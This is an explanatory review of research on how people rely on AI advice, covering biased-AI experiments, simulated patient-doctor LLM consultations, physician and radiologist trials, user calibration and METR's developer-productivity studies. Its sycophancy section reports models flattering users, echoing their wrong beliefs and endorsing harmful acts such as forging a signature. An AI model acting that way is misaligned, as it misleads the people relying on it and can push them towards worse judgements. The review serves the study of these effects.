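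Participants resisted the biased AI. Their relative AI reliance averaged 0.12 with the biased AI and 0.55 with the balanced one, while their relative self-reliance was 0.75 and 0.58 respectively. But the biased AI still influenced them. Its advice raised the odds of answering dengue rather than cold by about 58%, whereas the balanced AI's advice lowered them by 21%. Over the trials, even the answers participants gave before seeing the advice shifted towards dengue with the biased AI and away from dengue with the balanced one.

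von Felten and colleagues conclude that the biased AI amplified base rate neglect and that the balanced AI reduced it. The drift in first answers does suggest that participants learned from the AI, as they did in the experiments on inherited errors. It is less clear that base rate neglect was involved. Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as the base rates would suggest, although they chose influenza about as often as a cold. The researchers accept that anchoring could explain part of the pattern.

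The low relative AI reliance is also hard to interpret, because dengue was far more common among the test cases than the instructions implied. The cases shown with the balanced AI were spread evenly over the three diseases, and those shown with the biased AI included even more dengue. A participant who believed the instructions and rarely answered dengue would have scored badly. Graded by outcome, that participant relied too little on the biased AI, but they had a sensible reason to doubt it.

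### When the question contains the answer

In all these experiments, the AI's advice did not depend on what the user believed, but a chatbot's answer depends on how the user words the question. Someone who asks whether their new glasses could be causing their headaches will probably get an answer about glasses, while someone who asks what causes headaches will get a longer list of possible causes. The model may also be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In both cases, the chatbot may restate the user's own belief, and the user may mistake this for independent support.

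In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a patient's belief can distort a diagnosis. They turned 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset into simulated consultations. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient and one of six models played the doctor. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor chose one of four answers. In the standard version, the patient described the case evenly. In the biased version, the patient was convinced of a plausible wrong answer and emphasised whatever supported it, but did not leave out the facts against it.

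The researchers also tested three instructions for the model: to look for bias in what the patient said, to consider all relevant medical aspects, and to separate objective from subjective information before deciding. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of correct diagnoses. The last three show how much each instruction changed that percentage, in percentage points, when the patient was biased.

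| Model | Standard patient | Biased patient | Look for bias | Consider all aspects | Separate facts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |

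Accuracy fell by between 7 and 39 points when the patient was biased, and the two strongest models lost the least. With ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, 81% of the errors matched the patient's belief, so about 61% of all its consultations with a biased patient ended in the wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 46.7% of errors matched. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the one-third expected by chance among three wrong answers. That baseline is too low, because they had given the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which models would probably have chosen more often than the other two even without the patient's suggestion. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence.

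Only the instruction to consider all relevant aspects helped every model. It recovered about half the loss for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but little of it for the weakest models. Telling the models to look for bias made two of the six less accurate. The researchers suggest that a biased account is hard to recognise because it is mostly plausible descriptions of symptoms.

Passing the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, for the diagnosis worked better. Accuracy with biased patients rose for five of the six models, and for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo it went from 25.0% to 63.7%. Much of this gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis in general, since accuracy with standard patients rose too. With o1-mini making the diagnosis, a biased patient still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points, but by only 2.1 points when o1-mini also conducted the consultation. Some of the harm therefore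 seems to occur during the conversation, where the doctor's replies can reinforce the patient's story before the diagnosis.

The simulated patient was always wrong, so a model lost accuracy whenever it gave weight to the patient's opinion. Real patients are sometimes right about their illness, and a doctor who ignored their views would miss useful evidence. Zuo and colleagues describe their design as a stress test that may overstate the problem in ordinary consultations. The six models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. The simulation shows how a user's belief can change the advice, but no human took part, so it can't show how that advice then affects what the user believes.

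### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often models side with their users and how this affects people. They looked at more than agreement with factual claims. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that the user did what was right for them, the reply is flattering even though it contradicts the user.

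Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of messages. The first set was general requests for advice, where people had endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so far more often. The second was 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong, and the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The third set described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The researchers report that overall, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

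That zero reflects how the posts were selected, since the researchers used only those where the community had ruled against the poster. A model that judged disputes at random would also have sided with many of these posters. The excess on general advice is better evidence of bias towards the user, because there people endorsed some actions and not others.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded in a letter to *Science*, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), that sycophancy is a predictable by-product of training on signals from users. In their published reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. They had compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute, and got similar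 results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. They tested several models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on a benchmark of open-ended personal advice.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect on users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which online opinion had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic AI than with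 the critical one.

| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, source label varied (801 people) | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement.

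All three experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's opinion of their own conduct. This matters most for the live chats, where the average ratings were about 5.2 after the sycophantic AI and 4.2 after the critical one. In the imagined disputes, the consensus was that the participant was at fault, but nobody outside the conflicts discussed in the live chats had judged who was right, and some participants probably were. The chats therefore show that an AI can change how people judge their own behaviour, but not which group judged it more accurately.

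People did not seem to notice the flattery. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as 9% to 15% higher in quality, and often described the AI as objective, fair or honest. One reason may be the tone of the replies. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A user who expects flattery to be effusive might well mistake this for a balanced assessment.

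In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but sycophancy affected their judgement of the dispute just as much, so general distrust of AI did not measurably protect them. However, knowing that an adviser is an AI is different from knowing that it tends to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues suggest teaching people about this tendency but did not test whether doing so helps. It might, because participants who considered the adviser more objective were more influenced by its flattery.

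### When agreement is not a second opinion

The shop manager's case shows how much difference this knowledge could make. She is 60% sure that the weather caused the fall in sales, and she asks a chatbot, "Sales dropped because of the bad weather, didn't they?" The chatbot agrees and gives three sensible reasons. She now feels that two opinions support her theory.

The value of the agreement depends on how often the chatbot would also have agreed if she had been wrong:

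new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right / chance of agreement if she is wrong)

An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with a user in 80% of cases where she is right and 20% where she is wrong. If she starts out 60% sure, that ratio of 4 means agreement should make her 86% sure. Suppose instead that her wording leads a chatbot to repeat her view three times out of four, and that otherwise it judges the question independently with the same 80% accuracy. It would agree in 95% of cases where she is right (75% plus 80% of the remaining 25%) and in 80% where she is wrong (75% plus 20% of the remaining 25%). The ratio is then 1.19, so its agreement should make her 64% sure. If she treats the chatbot as independent, she will overestimate her chance of being right by 22 points.

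Disagreement would be much more informative than agreement. In this example the chatbot contradicts her only when it has judged the question independently, so its disagreement should lower her confidence to 27%, as an independent adviser's would. A user with confirmation bias does the opposite of what the evidence warrants by welcoming the chatbot's agreement and explaining away its disagreement.

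Asking more chatbots may not help. If three independent advisers agreed with her, she could be 99% sure. But suppose her wording leads all three chatbots to echo her at once three times out of four, and they judge independently the rest of the time. If all three agreed with her, she could then be only about 64% sure, because their agreement would mostly be due to her leading question.

The chatbot's reasons may be more useful than its agreement. If it mentions that the shop's online sales fell as much as its in-store sales, she can check the figures, which count as evidence regardless of why the chatbot mentioned them. She could also ask why sales fell without offering a theory. The chatbot would then have no opinion of hers to repeat, so if it named the weather, she would have better reason to treat the answer as a second opinion.

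## Rejecting AI advice that is right

People also reject AI advice that would have corrected them. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw advice without an explanation kept their own wrong answer in 70% of the cases where the AI was right. This kind of failure is easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary human error, whereas the AI's part in a mistake is plain when someone follows wrong advice.

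### Abandoning the better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one cause of it in five studies. Participants predicted either how successful business students had been or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which in most of the studies meant their own.

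Four of the studies varied whether participants saw the model's past results, the human's, both or neither before choosing the model or the human. The model was more accurate in every study, but participants who had seen its results chose it less often. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one of the four studies the difference could have been due to chance.

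Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the model missed a business student's true percentile by about 23 points on average, which would disappoint anyone who expected near perfection. The human forecasters missed by about 27 points, but a participant could easily fail to notice a four-point difference over 15 forecasts. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model's results and their own. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed (2.70 and 2.66). The loss of confidence is harder to justify in the airline task, where seeing the model's errors still put people off even though they were about half the size of the human errors.

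### When people prefer algorithms

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference, for advice from algorithms over advice from people. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and could then revise their estimate. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people (d = 0.42).

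Participants who preferred the algorithm still seem to have relied on it too little. The advice, an average of 415 people's estimates, was only one pound off. An average of so many guesses is usually much more accurate than a single guess, so participants should have given the advice a weight well above one half. People can therefore favour algorithms over human advisers and still rely too little on both.

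The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model, or were indifferent, until they saw its results. The studies also differ in whether the alternative to the algorithm is the user's own judgement. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any past results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's judgement, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence.

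Expertise can also reduce reliance on advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 laypeople on a weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the EU by a certain date. Laypeople gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice, while the professionals heavily discounted both, which suggests that they resisted advice of any kind. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. However, this comparison covers only three events, and the advice on one was badly wrong, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy experts generally lose by ignoring advice.

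Whether people reject algorithmic advice also depends on the task. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people relied on friends more than on recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes. This can be sensible, since a friend may have information about someone's taste that the system lacks. But Logg's participants also preferred algorithmic advice when predicting whether one person would find another attractive, so a subjective topic alone doesn't make people reject it.

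*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Their changes may make the forecasts a little worse, but that can be better than having people ignore the algorithm altogether.

### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known medical example, a randomised trial. In late 2023, 50 American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

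Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians who didn't use it (2 to 30).

The trial did not measure whether the physicians ignored good advice. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the text of each case with the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and some had never used the chatbot before, so they may have received worse answers. Sánchez notes that poor prompting, anchoring on a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions are untested explanations of the result. To separate them, researchers would have to count from the chat transcripts how often GPT-4 gave a physician a better answer than the one the physician submitted.

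Later results have been more favourable, even with the same model. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026).

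*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial that changed how physicians and the AI worked together. Seventy clinicians used a customised GPT system. The clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, then the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for those with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group. Because both the system and the way of working were new, it is unclear which one helped. Goh and colleagues had suggested training physicians to write better prompts, but neither of these later trials compared trained physicians with untrained ones.

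### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight experts give to an AI. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. For some cases they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had access only to the X-ray. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every estimate with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

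The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

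To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model similar to the one that Rastogi and colleagues used for anchoring:

final odds = (AI ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The AI ratio is the factor by which the AI's prediction should change the odds. For a rational radiologist, b (the weight on the AI) and d (the weight on their own judgement) would both equal 1, and they would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

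That version of the model also includes a second mistake, which is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the best estimate probably lies between 30% and 60%. But a radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source will take its 30% as further evidence of disease, because it is well above the usual 10%. With the fitted weights, the radiologist's estimate rises from 60% to 67%.

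Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its help but would not by itself make anyone less accurate than they would be without AI. Double counting, however, can make the AI harmful, and telling radiologists who double count to trust the AI more could increase the harm. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI's prediction full weight but still treated it as independent, the estimate would rise to 85%.

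For the same reason, the researchers calculate that either a radiologist or the AI should handle most cases alone, and that few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This would change if radiologists learned to combine the prediction properly with their own assessment.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The table shows the size of this second difference, with negative numbers meaning that the combination did worse.

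| Experiments | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row is the most relevant to underreliance. If people with AI score lower than the AI alone on tasks with a right answer, they must have rejected more correct advice than wrong advice. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%, so participants would have done better overall if they had always followed its advice.

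On a task with pictures of birds in the same experiment, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and the two together scored 90%. If participants had chosen at random when to follow the AI in disagreements, they would have scored between 73% and 81%, so they must have had some ability to tell when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

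Most of these experiments did not tell participants whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the same 74 papers and finds tentative evidence that people and AI performed better together in the studies that gave feedback. Dietvorst found that seeing a model make errors made people less willing to use it, but his participants had to accept or reject the model for all the forecasts that counted. Someone who decides case by case can use feedback to learn where the AI tends to fail.

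In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis for generative AI only. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Removing outlying experiments reduced this gap to 0.20.

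The two intervals overlap and the studies cover different systems and tasks, so the newer loss is not clearly larger than the earlier one. The automated method may also have introduced errors, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, an almost entirely new set of studies shows the same pattern. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, but this comparison cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

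### What changes as models improve

Users who overrule an AI indiscriminately lose more correct answers when the AI is more accurate. Suppose a user is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 85%, and their errors are unrelated. If the user overrules the AI in a random half of their disagreements, they will get on average 7.5 fewer answers right per 100 cases than if they always followed it. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, they will get 12.5 fewer right. A warning that makes users reject more advice indiscriminately would therefore do more harm with the more accurate AI.

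This argument depends on knowing how accurate the AI is on the user's own cases, which a benchmark score does not measure. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* reviews 30 studies and rates most of them at high risk of bias, mainly because they used cases with known diagnoses. Goh's cases came from real patients, but the researchers excluded simple and extremely rare ones, and the written cases already included the findings. In practice, someone has to decide what to tell the AI and may leave out a crucial fact.

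An expert who knows the AI's average accuracy can still overestimate how often it is right when the two disagree. If a specialist is right in 90% of cases and the AI in 95%, again with unrelated errors, the AI is right in only about 68% of their disagreements. Specific evidence about the patient could easily justify overruling the AI.

### Bias or extra information?

An expert who overrules an AI may have information that the AI lacks. Agarwal's experiment partly supports this. The clinical history made radiologists more accurate, and their own estimates added information about the right answer beyond the AI's prediction. The best combination of their estimates and the AI's predictions would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone outperformed 78%.

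But extra information does not explain all of the radiologists' resistance. Having the clinical history did not measurably increase how far they departed from the AI, as it should have if extra information were the main reason. Most of them would also have matched the expert panel more closely by simply following the AI. The radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that fear of being sued for a missed disease made them unwilling to do so.

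These radiologists therefore had useful information of their own and still gave the AI too little weight. The balance could differ in other jobs. A social worker who has visited a family, for example, may have far more information that the AI lacks than a radiologist does. An employer could find out when overruling the AI helps by asking staff to record their reasons and then comparing the outcomes. If overrides turn out well when staff cite a fact the AI lacked and badly when they don't, staff should keep overruling the AI when they have such a fact and be more reluctant to do so otherwise.

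## How well users judge the AI's accuracy and their own

To decide when to overrule an AI, most users have to estimate for themselves how likely it is to be wrong. They must judge three separate things: how often the AI is right in general, whether it is right in the case at hand, and how well they perform when they use it. A lawyer might know that a chatbot gets about 90% of legal citations right but not know which of the ten in front of her is false. She might also believe that the chatbot saves her time when her work takes an hour longer with it.

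Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 of them are right. The table uses invented numbers to compare two users who each rate 300 of an AI's answers.

| Confidence that the AI is right | Answers | Right: calibrated user | Right: overconfident user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 45 |
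| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 65 |

The overconfident user's confidence is too high by 5, 15 and 25 points, or 15 on average. Researchers call this average gap the expected calibration error.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a user who gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Finding the errors also takes discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The calibrated user in the table scores 0.71 and the overconfident one 0.59.

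### Judging a chatbot's answers

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with users' confidence in the answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

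| Model and type of question | Model's accuracy | AUC: model's confidence | AUC: users' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at this.

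Some of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which probably made the models less accurate than users had reason to expect. But this doesn't explain why users were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since someone who overestimates a model's accuracy can still rate its right answers higher than its wrong ones.

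A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Users were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that users processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of accuracy. They suggest, but did not test, that models may learn to write overly convincing explanations because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed answers.

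Even users who could see a model's confidence would miss many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model whose confidence is well calibrated but whose answers are wrong 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

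The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now old, and no one appears to have published a comparable test of users' beliefs about 2026 models. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, but users may be no better at spotting the errors that remain.

### Judging one's own performance

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024, originally titled *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*) tested whether people know how well they perform when using AI. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, then estimated how many they had got right. Those using AI had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message per question.

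| Group | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: with AI (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2: with AI (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2: without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI clearly raised people's scores, although ChatGPT alone did slightly better than the average person using it (13.65). Participants with AI overestimated their scores by nearly four points, even in Study 2, where they could earn a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

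Study 2 recruited groups with and without AI and found no clear difference in how much they overestimated their performance. Discrimination was also about the same, with an AUC of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. Study 1 did find a larger bias with AI, but it compared its participants with people from an earlier study by other researchers. The headline of *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, therefore goes further than the evidence.

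AI users' self-assessments look worse if we count errors. In Study 2, people with AI made 6.7 errors on average and thought they had made 2.9, whereas people without AI made 10.3 and thought they had made 6.4. Someone deciding whether to check their work needs to know how many errors are left, and the AI users underestimated this by more than half.

Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The correlations for the other two parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use, were weaker. These results suggest that technical knowledge alone does little to prevent overestimation. They don't show that teaching people about AI makes them worse at judging themselves,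 because the literacy ratings were self-reported and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test scores.

Poor performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared among people using AI. In Study 1, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves by 4.5 points and the highest by only 1.7, but the researchers' statistical model could explain this with a bias that everyone shared. To explain the results of people working without AI, the researchers also had to assume that people had a less reliable sense of their own ability. The AI had made people's scores more alike, so differences in their own ability mattered less.

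### Developers who thought they were faster

Users can also misjudge whether an AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI tools.

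The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the developers' later estimate would have been 22 percentage points too favourable. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

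The slowdown did not reappear in a newer experiment that METR (2026) reported in February. It began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (−38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both ranges include no effect, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason, so the study missed some of the people and tasks with the most to gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

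The update changes the answer to whether AI slows developers down, but it includes no new comparison of the time they thought they saved with the time they actually saved. If the tools have improved enough, what developers wrongly believed about their time savings in early 2025 may now be roughly true, even if they have not become better at judging those savings.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

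METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to the staff knowing about the earlier gap between perceived and measured value and adjusting for it. That would suggest people can correct a misjudgement once they know about it. But the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well, and nobody measured how much they gained.

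### Why experience corrects so little

The developers had used AI for weeks and were still wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. One likely reason is that, like most users, they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

Users never discover many of the AI's errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 15 of 100 answers wrong and the user discovers one error in five. The user sees three errors and may conclude that the chatbot is 97% accurate. The errors the user discovers will tend to be the obvious ones, so the user may also conclude that the chatbot's errors are easy to spot.

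Users can't reliably judge an AI's accuracy by checking a few answers. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a user who checks 30 answers has about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors.

Participants in Study 1 by Fernandes and colleagues judged the AI's accuracy less well after using it. Before the task, they estimated on average that ChatGPT alone would get 16.5 of the 20 questions right. Afterwards they estimated 17.7, but the true figure was 13.65. The spread of the answers shows that a few people gave impossible figures above 20, which inflates both averages. But the estimate also rose, from 16.4 to 17.8, among the 81 participants who scored exactly 14 or 16, whose answers show no sign of this problem. Participants had used the AI 20 times without learning which answers were right.

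The wording of a chatbot's answer gives users little indication of whether it is correct, because the prose may be equally polished either way, whereas an unsure colleague may hesitate. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites earlier psychological research in which people were strongly overconfident about material that felt fluent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) adds that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. Users do respond to wording that expresses doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure".

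Experience with an AI on one task may also mislead users about the next. Recent models answered most of Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions correctly but got the one about a character's vehicle wrong, though it looks no harder to a user than the rest. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on one kind of question and 70% on another. A user who sees equal numbers of each but can't tell the two kinds apart may correctly estimate the AI's overall accuracy at about 85%, but will then check the first kind too often and the second too little.

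### Do false beliefs cause overreliance?

If people follow wrong advice because they overestimate the AI, correcting their beliefs should help. There is some evidence that beliefs affect reliance. For example, Lu and Yin found that people relied more on a model when they learned it had been more accurate.

However, people can rely too much on a system without overestimating it. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability and still failed to check the gauges. In Study 1 by Fernandes and colleagues, 145 participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often copying in the questions and accepting the answers. They overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, only slightly more than the average overestimate of 3.5. Reliance may also cause overestimation, since in the chatbot experiments described earlier, wrong advice itself made people more confident.

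Judging a model's accuracy better doesn't always lead to better answers either. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that expresses doubt when its internal confidence is low, by keeping only the responses whose wording matched that confidence. Users' calibration and discrimination improved, but the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. Users who could look up the answer, ask an expert or postpone the decision might have benefited more.

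Some people may also keep using an AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy or speed. Developers in METR's first trial did not have to use the AI tools even when they were allowed to. They may have used them because they believed the tools saved time, or because they preferred less tiring work. One developer in the later study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who use AI because it makes work less tiring might keep using it even if they were shown that it saves no time.

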